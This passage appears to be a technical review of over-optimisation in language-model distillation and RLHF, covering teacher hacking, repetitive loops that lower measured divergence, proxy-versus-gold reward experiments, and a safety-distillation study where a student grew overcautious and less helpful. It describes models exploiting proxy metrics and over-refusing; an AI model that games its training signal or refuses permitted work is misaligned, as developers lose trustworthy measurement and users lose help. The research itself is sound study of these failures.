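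### How the gold metric can rise while the proxy falls

Tiapkin and colleagues describe teacher hacking as the exploitation of the teacher's imperfections, but their measurements are also compatible with a different account. To see why, define the student's shortfall on a response y as

ln [t(y) / s(y)],

where t(y) and s(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the response. The shortfall is positive when the student gives it less probability than the teacher does. It follows from the definition of forward KL that

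proxy = average shortfall on the teacher's responses,

gold = teacher's distance from the oracle + average shortfall on the oracle's responses.

The teacher does not change during distillation, so its distance from the oracle is constant. If the gold metric rises while the proxy falls, the student must be improving relative to the teacher on text that the teacher would write, but getting worse relative to it on text that the oracle would write.

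The student may be losing an advantage, as it did in the two-answer example when it moved past the true 50/50 split to the teacher's 70/30. This would happen if the student were exploiting or copying the teacher's flaws.

But a student that was never better than its teacher can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the teacher underestimates the third.

| Model | Split between A, B and C (per cent) | Proxy | Gold |
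|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 45 / 45 / 10 | – | 0 |
| Teacher | 50 / 48 / 2 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Student, early | 65 / 33 / 2 | 0.049 | 0.135 |
| Student, late | 51 / 48.8 / 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.298 |

Between the early and late stages, the student learns the teacher's split between A and B almost perfectly and nearly stops producing C. The proxy still improves because the teacher rarely gives C, but the gold metric more than doubles because the oracle gives C 10% of the time. The late student gives C only a tenth of the probability that the teacher does, so its error on C comes from failing to imitate the teacher on a rare answer, not from copying the teacher's error.

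Knowing the teacher's own distance from the oracle would help to decide between these accounts, but Tiapkin and colleagues do not report it. If it was below 18.8 on XSum, the student on fixed data was, on average, worse than its teacher throughout training, and the late rise meant that it was falling further behind on the oracle's text. This seems more likely, because the teacher had more than three times as many parameters as the student and both had learned from the oracle. If the distance was above 18.8, the student was better than its teacher for a time, and some of the rise could have come from losing that advantage.

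The answer affects what we can claim about broader data. A student that falls behind on the oracle's text is failing to imitate the teacher well, so broader data could fix this without correcting the teacher.

The way soft distillation works plausibly explains why fixed data would cause over-optimisation. The loss guarantees that the student will match the teacher perfectly only if the training text can include everything the teacher might write, and one response per prompt falls far short of that. At each position, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all the possible next words, so it can learn that the teacher would open a summary with an unusual word 2 per cent of the time. But it does not learn how the teacher would continue from that word unless a response in the data starts with it. Additional responses and prompts provide more of these continuations.

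The same reasoning applies to the test with fewer articles. The proxy curves nearly coincided, so the students imitated the teacher about equally well on the teacher's text. The difference in their gold scores must have arisen on the oracle's text. An experimenter with an oracle could check this by measuring the student's shortfall on the oracle's responses throughout training.

### What changed along with diversity

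The XSum experiments varied several quantities together. The table assumes 50 epochs of 200,000 examples, as in the paper's main text.

| Training data | Articles | Different responses | Uses of each response | Uses of each article | Gold metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all articles | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 50 | Falls, then rises |
| Fixed, half the articles | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 100 | Worse |
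| Fixed, a fifth of the articles | 40,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 250 | Worst |
| Fixed, two responses per article | 200,000 | 400,000 | 25 | 50 | Better |
| Fixed, three responses per article | 200,000 | 600,000 | About 17 | 50 | Better still |
| 90% fixed, 10% fresh | 200,000 | About 1.2 million | 45 if fixed, 1 if fresh | 50 | Levels off |
| All fresh | 200,000 | 10 million | 1 | 50 | Falls throughout |

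When the student received more responses per article, it also saw each one less often, so the benefit could come from greater variety, less repetition, or both. In the mixture with 10 per cent fresh text, the student still saw each fixed response about 45 times, yet the gold metric no longer rose. Heavy repetition is evidently not enough to cause the late rise when the student also trains on plenty of new text.

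In the test with fewer articles, the number of different responses and the number of times the student trained on each response stayed the same, but each article came up more often. With 40,000 articles, the student trained on each one 250 times, compared with 50 times with the full set. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the worse gold metric to lower diversity, but repetition of the same prompts could explain it equally well. One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare students after the same number of uses of each article, for instance after 10 epochs on the narrow set and 50 on the full set. That comparison would also be confounded, because the students would have taken different numbers of training steps.

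Having fewer prompts is also different from having less varied ones. Forty thousand news articles taken at random from a larger collection cover much the same subjects as the collection does. A more direct test of diversity would train one student on 40,000 articles on every subject and another on 40,000 articles only about sport, then test both on the same mixed set of held-out prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues did not run such a test or report any score for how much their prompts differ. They varied the number of prompts and responses, which probably changed diversity as well. Their lay summary goes somewhat further than the experiment by recommending a wide range of prompts to keep the student from exploiting its teacher's flaws.

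Developers may not always need to separate the effects of prompt number, variety and repetition, because collecting more prompts usually increases variety and also reduces repetition. But these experiments would give a developer little help in choosing between 40,000 carefully varied prompts and 200,000 ordinary ones.

### Power laws and unfinished training

A developer without an oracle can still measure the proxy, and Tiapkin and colleagues propose a warning sign that relies on it alone. With fresh data, the proxy distance followed a power law,

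proxy ≈ a × k^(−b),

where k is the amount of training and a and b are constants. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With fixed data, the proxy departed from this line at about the stage when teacher hacking appeared, so a bend in the curve might reveal the problem.

In the test with fewer articles, the proxy curves for the three sets of articles were almost the same, although their gold metrics differed. A developer who used the warning sign to choose between the sets would therefore have no reason to prefer the full one. Nor could the developer use it to distinguish teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, which also bends the curve.

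To recognise a departure from the line, a developer also has to know where the line would have gone. Tiapkin and colleagues could see this from their runs with fresh data, but a developer who can do such a run could use the resulting student instead. Otherwise, the developer has to extend the line from the early part of the fixed-data run, and the paper gives no threshold for how large a departure should cause concern. A bend in the proxy curve is still easy to check for and a reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

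The power law also gives an estimate of how much more training the students on fresh data would have needed to get closer to the teacher. On XSum, the proxy-distance axis runs from 17.7 down to 7.08. If those were the distances at 0.3 and 50 epochs, b is about 0.18, and each doubling of training reduces the distance by about 12 per cent. Halving the final distance of 7.08 would then take about 48 times as much training. A 250-million-parameter student may be unable to match an 800-million-parameter teacher exactly, however long it trains.

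The students on fresh data therefore stopped well short of their teacher. Had they reached it, their gold distance would have equalled the teacher's own distance from the oracle. If that distance is above 16.8, the gold metric must eventually rise even with an endless supply of new responses; if it is lower, the metric could keep falling. The experiment shows that fresh data prevented a late rise over 50 epochs, but not that it would do so in the unlimited training that the definition describes.

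### Reliability and related findings

The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, and it smooths the plotted curves. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the contrast between fixed and fresh responses, which appeared on three datasets, with three combinations of model sizes and under three losses. The evidence that fewer prompts cause harm is weaker, because the harm appeared on two datasets but was almost absent on the third, and all three tests used the same pair of models. The harm may also be modest. On XSum, all the gold values for the three sets of articles lie between 18.8 and 20.8, including those from early in training.

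Both metrics are also averages of differences in probability. Tiapkin and colleagues do not identify a particular mistake that a student learned to exploit or report whether people would notice that the later summaries were worse.

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues in 2025, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Some later work studies related problems. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) considers training that collects a student's text and the teacher's guidance once and then reuses them, and observes that unreliable guidance in this fixed set can influence the student repeatedly. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a failure in which a student lowers its measured distance from the teacher by writing repetitive passages that the teacher then continues.

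## On-policy distillation in larger models

In the T5 experiments, students that wrote their own training text kept moving towards the oracle for 50 epochs. Developers now use the same basic method on much larger models, where it protects less reliably against over-optimisation. It works well when the student starts close to its teacher, sometimes with only one prompt. In one experiment with a more distant teacher, however, a student trained on about 17,000 prompts and only fresh responses became more repetitive and did not improve at mathematics.

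### The on-policy objective

The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies a probability for each token in it. The token's score is

a = ln(t / s),

where t and s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token after everything the student has written so far. Training makes a token more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05 has a score of ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If we add up the scores in each response and average over the student's responses, the result is minus the reverse KL divergence. Raising the scores therefore brings the student closer to the teacher.

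The simplest version of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens the student generated. Other versions compare the student's and teacher's probabilities at every position, either for the student's most likely tokens or for the whole vocabulary.

On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole response, while a teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) quotes figures from the Qwen3 technical report for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Starting from a model with 55.0 per cent accuracy, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

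*Mismatch Matters* lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as other open models whose developers use the method. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Qwen3's developers used it to pass abilities to smaller models, MiMo's used it to combine several specialised teachers, and GLM-5's used it to recover abilities from earlier stages of training. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

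Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the teacher's probabilities depend on what the student has already written. In one of its examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignores that they melt. The teacher, which can solve the problem itself, gives low probability to the phrases that begin the mistake. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the preceding text.

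### Repetitive loops

*Mismatch Matters* describes a more damaging effect of context. The teacher was Qwen3-8B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model without instruction training. The student made one pass through about 17,000 mathematics problems, writing four new responses to each. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of the student's responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8 per cent before training to 48.4 per cent afterwards.

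The paper measures accuracy by Avg@8, the average over eight attempts at each problem, across nine mathematics benchmarks. The student scored 6.9 per cent both before and after training, while its teacher scored 36.6 per cent. The student's average response grew from 13,465 tokens to 22,395, and 65.5 per cent of its responses contained no final answer in the required format. In one response, it repeated a fluent paragraph about logarithms 399 times. In another, it correctly answered a question about resonance, then kept making up exercises and answering them until it reached the length limit.

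The teacher does little to correct such loops because it predicts each token from the text before it, and after many copies of a sentence, the most likely continuation is another copy. The authors took naturally occurring loops, built contexts with different numbers of repetitions, and measured the divergence on the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence by a factor of 63. When the teacher took over generation 200 tokens after a loop had begun, it continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases. They call the phenomenon student-induced teacher hacking.

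The training formula gives the student no direct reward for entering a loop, although that name suggests that the student benefits from doing so. Each score depends only on the two models' probabilities for one token, so agreement later in a loop does not raise the score of the token that opened it. A loop can persist because the scores inside it are close to zero and hardly push the student to leave. It is less clear why loops became more common. The authors conjecture that the cause is the interaction between the objective and a teacher whose judgements depend on the student's text. Very large penalties may also have played a part, since the 1 per cent of tokens with the most negative scores contributed nearly half of the total gradient, which determines how the student's weights change.

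The experiment shows that a response can be useless even when the divergence is near zero. It is unclear whether this is over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the authors tested accuracy only at the end of training. Accuracy may have risen and then fallen, or it may never have improved.

The same method worked with a second pair of models. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, a version of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 37.1 to 45.7 per cent, not far below the teacher's 49.2, and the average response became shorter. The two models' most likely tokens on the student's text initially overlapped more than the Qwen3 pair's did. But the pairs also differ in size, model family and previous training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

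### Answers the student almost never gives

Sampling creates another problem, because a token's score has an effect only when the student samples that token. If the student gives a token probability s and the teacher gives it probability t, the token's average contribution per draw is s ln(t/s).

| Student's probability | Score when the student writes it | Average contribution per draw |
|---|---|---|
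| 0.1 | 1.79 | 0.179 |
| 0.01 | 4.09 | 0.041 |
| 0.0002 | 8.01 | 0.0016 |

As the student produces the token less often, the token's score rises, but the opportunities to apply that score fall faster, so the correction gets weaker.

*Mismatch Matters* measured how often this is a problem. Outside the loops, the teacher's top token was missing from the student's 16 most likely tokens at 1.32 per cent of positions. The student's median probability for such a token was roughly 1 in 4,900. With four draws, 95.5 per cent of these positions had less than a 1 per cent chance of producing that token. Drawing ten times as many responses would raise the median chance to only about 0.8 per cent. Scoring the whole vocabulary would remove the dependence on sampling, but reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so the correction would still be small.

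A method called TIDE concentrates on the positions where the student and teacher disagree most. When the student overuses a token, TIDE replaces the score a with 2(e^(a/2) − 1), which is almost the same as a for small disagreements but never falls below −2. When the student neglects the teacher's preferred tokens, TIDE trains it directly on the teacher's probabilities for its 16 most likely tokens, whether or not the student wrote any of them.

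| Training signal | Avg@8 (per cent) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.87 | 22,400 |
| Only the positions with the worst mismatch | 14.58 | 29,700 |
| The same, with limited penalties | 18.57 | 23,600 |
| Only the teacher's neglected tokens | 18.32 | 13,900 |
| Full TIDE | 20.34 | 7,300 |

Every row uses the same prompts and the same number of fresh responses per prompt, so the improvement comes from the loss and not from broader data. For the closer pair, where standard distillation already worked, TIDE added only one percentage point. The experiments covered no other pairs and no subject besides mathematics.

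### Differences from the T5 experiments

The loss is the most directly tested difference between this failure and the T5 result. The T5 students used soft distillation, whereas the Qwen3 student received a score only for the token it wrote. Training on the teacher's neglected tokens alone more than doubled accuracy, so the choice of signal clearly matters. However, that change removed the dependence on sampling and, at the same time, replaced reverse KL with a form of forward KL.

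The experiments also differ in who wrote the text used to measure agreement. The T5 students couldn't improve their forward KL by writing something easy to predict, because the teacher and the oracle wrote the test responses. In the Qwen3 run, the student wrote the contexts in which it was compared with the teacher. In the repetition test, the divergence collapsed when only the number of repetitions changed, which supports this part of the explanation. This can't be the whole explanation, because on-policy training worked in the T5 experiments.

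The Qwen3 student's responses were also long, up to 7,168 tokens in training, and nobody appears to have tested whether shorter responses would stop the loops. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the length limit for the more closely matched DeepSeek pair, and accuracy rose steadily as they raised it from 1,024 to 7,168 tokens. Length alone therefore doesn't cause the failure, although it may make the failure worse in a poorly matched pair.

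The Qwen3 student had no equivalent of the T5 students' initial training on oracle responses. A proper test would start several copies of one student at different distances from one teacher, then train them on the same prompts.

### Fresh data and varied data

Freshness and variety are separate properties of training data. A student that answers one question a thousand times produces fresh responses, but all from a single prompt. A stored collection of answers to a million questions is varied, but it goes stale as the student changes.

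*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which expanding the set of prompts hurt the student when the responses came from its initial version and stayed frozen, but helped when the student regenerated them. The survey adds that the runs used unequal numbers of tokens and that each configuration ran only once.

At the other extreme, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on one randomly chosen mathematics problem. The teacher was a copy of the same model after reinforcement learning. Over 20 training steps, the student generated 5,120 solutions to the problem and approximately matched its teacher on AIME 2024.

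Hou and colleagues tried the same idea with 24 problems, training the DeepSeek student on one at a time. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 42.4 per cent to between 48.0 and 51.7, compared with 53.7 for the full set of 17,000 problems. Training on eight hard problems gave 53.6. Even problems that neither model could solve were useful, because the teacher scores each step of the reasoning whether or not the final answer is right. Hard problems had an advantage mainly because they led to longer solutions, and it almost vanished when all solutions had the same length limit.

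One of these runs lasted 2,000 steps. If each step used the usual 512 responses, the student wrote about a million solutions to one problem. Its accuracy on other problems levelled off after 300 steps and did not decline. This is the strongest evidence here that fresh responses can prevent over-optimisation without varied prompts. The T5 finding that fewer articles made summaries worse is consistent with this, because those students reused a fixed set of responses.

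One problem may have been enough because of what the students learned. On held-out problems, the tokens that moved closest to the teacher were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark a change of direction in an argument. A single long problem can exercise such habits many times, but it is unlikely to teach many unrelated facts, such as the capitals of fifty countries. The teachers in the single-prompt runs described so far were also further-trained versions of their students, so there was relatively little to transfer.

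Wang, Lyu and colleagues give the fullest account of how many prompts on-policy distillation needs. They trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher that had received further training in mathematics. The student trained on a single prompt averaged 44.74 per cent on competition problems, compared with 46.77 per cent for the student trained on 3,840 prompts. Both students wrote 3,840 responses in total, so the amount of fresh text was the same. In a similar experiment with code, a student trained on 48 prompts scored within 0.10 points of one trained on 22,618.

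The choice of prompts mattered more than these figures suggest. Training on a single code prompt led to scores between 50.03 and 61.37, depending on the prompt. The untrained student scored 53.30, so some prompts made it worse. In another comparison, a 30-billion-parameter teacher was distilled into a 4-billion-parameter student on 48 prompts. Difficult problems from DeepMath gave a mathematics score of 42.8, while school-level problems from GSM8K gave 31.1. Training on roughly the same number of tokens did not close the gap.

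The best source of prompts also depended on the teacher. With the mathematics teacher, DeepMath prompts gave a mathematics score of 46.51 and code prompts 30.89. With a teacher trained on code, the scores were 24.84 with DeepMath prompts and 34.06 with code prompts. Drawing a fixed total of 48 prompts from five domains instead of three shifted the gains between skills, improving instruction following and tool use but lowering scores on difficult science questions by 4.16 points. Careful selection did not consistently beat random sampling, so a developer without a strong reason to prefer one source may do as well by sampling at random.

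A narrow set of prompts can also be harmless when the responses are fixed. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), each training set contained 64,000 reasoning examples that a model had written in advance, ranging from 128 for each of 500 problems to four for each of 16,000. Accuracy stayed nearly flat across that range for all four base models trained on them. This resembles the T5 result for translation more than the one for news summaries. Long solutions to the same problem may differ enough to make up for having fewer problems.

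In these studies, how closely the student matched the teacher at the start seems to predict success better than the number of prompts. The DeepSeek student improved with one problem, while the Qwen3 student failed with the whole collection that problem came from. Hou and colleagues used a richer signal, comparing 16 tokens at each position, but Thinking Machines also succeeded with one prompt while scoring only the sampled tokens.

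### Mistakes and attitudes that come from the teacher

Fresh responses also can't make a teacher's judgements correct. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had student models write 16 responses to each prompt, then compared right and wrong solutions by total reverse KL. The distillation loss favoured the wrong solution, which had the lower divergence, for 21.7 to 65.6 per cent of prompts, depending on the task and the models. Larger teachers helped little, and on one general-knowledge benchmark the proportion rose from 59.7 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to 65.6 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one.

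These percentages depend on answer length as well as the teacher's knowledge. The divergence is a sum over tokens, so a short wrong answer may have an advantage over a long correct one. But sequence-level distillation minimises the same sum. More prompts of the same kind would leave any preference for short answers in place, as the earlier results on fixed teacher error would predict.

Low divergence also does not reliably indicate that a partly wrong solution is worth keeping. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 99 points where a student had made an error and tested whether the teacher did better by continuing or by going back. The gap between the two models' probabilities predicted the better choice with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.392, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The sample was small, and the gap only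 approximated KL divergence.

A teacher's habits can also become stronger in the student. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was the same model as the student, Qwen3-VL-4B, but with written safety rules added to its prompt. These rules made the teacher's responses shorter and more cautious. The student trained for three epochs on about 9,000 examples that mixed safety questions, general questions and harmless questions that models often refuse. Judges preferred the trained student to the original model 64.5 per cent of the time on safety but only 25.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness, where 50 per cent would mean no change.

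Wen and colleagues attribute the loss to reverse KL, which amplified the teacher's caution. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 45.9 per cent, but safety fell to 50.8. Their method recalibrates the teacher before distillation, using a mixture of cautious and fuller responses. They did not test whether more varied prompts would have helped, but the mixed training set and fresh responses were not enough to preserve helpfulness.

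A student model can pick up its teacher's attitudes even when the training questions are unrelated to those attitudes. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained some versions of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and others to be less willing. These teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained students from other model families, or an older Qwen generation, on those answers, then tested them on management decisions in which one option risked harming someone. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful option 58.7 per cent of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, but only 31.0 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one.

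Much of this influence came from about 2 per cent of the tokens, at positions where the two teachers would have continued differently. These tokens were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", so filtering for correct answers did not remove the attitude. Leaving them out of the loss reduced the difference between students by 29 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 59 per cent for Granite-4.1-8B, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not consistently reduce it.

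Tang and Yen also tested on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 35.8 per cent of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4 per cent with the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 42.5 and 33.4 per cent. The differences were smaller than with teacher-written answers, though the two experiments used different sets of questions. Tang and Yen tested teachers based on a Mistral model only with teacher-written answers, and the effect was weaker there and almost absent in one of the three students.

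## Experiments with a synthetic true reward

Distillation is complete when the student matches its teacher's probabilities exactly, but reinforcement learning against a reward model has no natural end point unless the developer adds a penalty for drift, because some response can nearly always score a little higher. To find out when higher scores stop reflecting real improvement, experimenters replace human judges with a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. Their results suggest that a reward model trained on more comparisons is harder to over-optimise, and that the choice of language model used to write the compared responses matters a great deal. The experiments provide much less evidence about variety itself, because nearly every one that broadened the data also enlarged it or changed something else.

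### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues introduced the experimental design that later work followed in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which response was labelled as better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and used the gold model only to evaluate the results.

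They optimised either with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, or with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the weights fixed and picks the response with the highest proxy score out of n. The paper gives an example in which best-of-n sampling used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose an answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34.

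Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of KL(optimised model‖starting model), and shift the scores so that the starting model averages zero. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises near the model's starting point, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so an example needs only the two constants. With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gold score changes as follows.

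| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β = 2, where the gold score peaks at α²/4β = 0.6. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) Halving β would move the peak to d = 4 and double its height. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score would reach about 1.48 at a KL divergence of about 55, then decline.

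Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is doubtful near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, and they found a smaller β with larger proxies. If broader data helps by covering unfamiliar responses, it should also lower β.

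### More comparisons from the same source

More comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but α and β changed less regularly than they did with larger proxies, so the study gives no formula for how much over-optimisation a given amount of data prevents.

Training the reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons barely changed its validation loss. A model that guesses at random has a loss of about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as four passes over 2,000, reduced it to 0.655.

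This still tested the quantity of data rather than its breadth. All the comparisons came from the same pool of instructions and the same language model. The larger set presumably contained more kinds of instruction, but only because it was a bigger sample of the same distribution. The paper has no test of breadth, such as one contrasting 8,000 comparisons on summarisation alone with 8,000 on many tasks.

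Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. The validation comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, so two datasets with different coverage could produce equal losses on their own validation sets and still yield reward models that differ in robustness.

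Developers now use far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, 260 times as many as Gao and colleagues collected. Its collection method repeatedly searches for preference data on which the current reward model performs badly. This is closer to deliberate coverage than simply accumulating data, but the paper doesn't test the resulting models against a gold reward.

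### Comparisons from later rounds

Another way to change the reward model's data is to repeat the whole procedure. After each round of optimisation, the language model writes new responses, judges compare them, and the developer trains a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve for reinforcement learning would imply for k rounds. If α and β stay the same and each round covers a distance of d/k, the final gold score is

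d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the example with a peak of 1.48, dividing the same distance into four rounds would add βd ln 4, or about 2.05. They did not run the experiment and warned that their assumptions might fail.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each round, the latest language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy, reset the language model to its original state and optimised it for 6,000 steps. They measured the results on 2,000 other instructions, usually with eight random seeds.

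Because they reset both models, the proxy's training data is the main thing that distinguishes the fourth round from the first.

| Data for the proxy | Comparisons | Who wrote the responses | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Starting model | Below zero past a KL divergence of about 200 |
| Fourth round only | 1,000 | Model from the third round | Stays positive |
| Sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Starting model and three later models | Slightly better |
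| All four rounds pooled | 4,000 | Starting model and three later models | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

The first two rows have the same number of comparisons from a single model each, yet one proxy led to a collapse and the other did not. What changed was whether the comparisons included the sort of response that optimisation produces. This is what the coverage bounds predict, including the lower bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, and it fits the view of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey that calls the "off-policy nature of preference data" a major bottleneck. (Data is off-policy when some other model, or an older version of the same one, wrote it.)

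Mixing responses from four models instead of one increased diversity without adding data, and it made only a slight difference. Pooling helped more, but it also quadrupled the data, so most of its benefit over the mixed sample probably comes from quantity. Wolf and colleagues also connect this result to earlier work on dataset size. Quantity may have mattered especially here because 1,000 comparisons is below the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, although the two setups differ too much for that threshold to apply exactly.

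The experiment also includes a small test of prompt diversity. As the paper describes the algorithm, every round uses the same instructions, so a random sample from four rounds includes some instructions several times and omits others. If a quarter of the sample comes from each round, it should include about 680 of the 1,000 instructions. A second version used each instruction exactly once and did a little better at KL divergences between 100 and 250. Wolf and colleagues conclude that repeated prompts play a minor role. But both samples came from one general-purpose dataset, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

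Combining proxies worked no better than pooling data. Averaging the scores of the proxies from all rounds gave no clear gain over using only the latest proxy. With 160-million-parameter proxies, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the result for pooled data by the fourth round.

Better data also did not help an over-optimised language model recover when Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of resetting it. The model's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. This isn't a fair test of the formula with ln k, which assumes that distance accumulates from round to round. The result appears to count against the formula, but each round ran well past the point where the gold score peaked.

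Even with pooled data and resets, some over-optimisation remained after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but the two distributions of scores separated again at high KL divergences in every round. A small number of badly overrated responses can go unnoticed in an average, the case that worried Kwa and colleagues.

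### The same responses in a different order

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) investigates why online preference training beats offline training when both start with the same comparisons. Unlike Wolf and colleagues, who changed the supervisor's training data, Tang, Guo and colleagues changed the language model's. One of their hypotheses was that online training uses more diverse responses.

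An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the response pairs in four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In offline training, a 770-million-parameter language model learned from these pairs directly. In online training, a proxy of the same size learned from the pairs first, and the language model then wrote two new responses to each prompt for the proxy to label. Both methods used the same loss, which raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's until the difference reaches a set margin. The success metric was how often the gold model preferred the trained model's responses to those of a model trained directly on gold preferences.

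Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

To test the coverage hypothesis, Tang and colleagues saved all the labelled pairs from an online run, which at 32 prompts per step and 4,000 steps came to 128,000. Training a new copy of the starting model on those pairs in their original order repeats the online run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. The shuffled set contains the same prompts, responses and labels, so if coverage were the explanation, it should have closed most of the gap between offline and online training. On three of the datasets, it did little better than the original offline pairs. On the chat dataset it came close to online training,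 which Tang and colleagues treat as a probable exception. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped markedly with enough shuffling.

A diverse collection of responses was therefore not enough on its own. The order also matters, presumably because a comparison is most useful when the model is currently likely to write the responses being compared. A model can learn to rank two responses it would never write, and this need not change the responses it does write. Offline training made the models better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but they still wrote worse responses than the online models.

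Higher-quality responses did not solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues took the models from the end of online training, had them write new pairs and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on this data improved only slightly on the starting model. Data from a model close to the starting one did help. Such data resembles what an online run produces early on. Song, Swamy and colleagues' theory of preference training likewise assumes that the stored responses come from the starting model.

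In the T5 distillation experiments, by contrast, fresh text from the teacher worked about as well as text from the student. The difference may arise because a preference label contains far less information than a teacher's full set of probabilities.

The proxy became less accurate on the language model's new responses as online training continued, because those responses looked less and less like the proxy's training pairs. Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why online training over-optimised too. They used the same prompts in every condition and evaluated on prompts from the training set, so the study doesn't address prompt diversity.

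### More prompts or more responses

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of diversity directly by spreading a fixed number of responses to be judged over many prompts or few. The larger total was 48,000 responses, divided among 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four. The prompts came from a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, which already included two responses to each prompt. The language models Curie and Alpaca supplied the rest.

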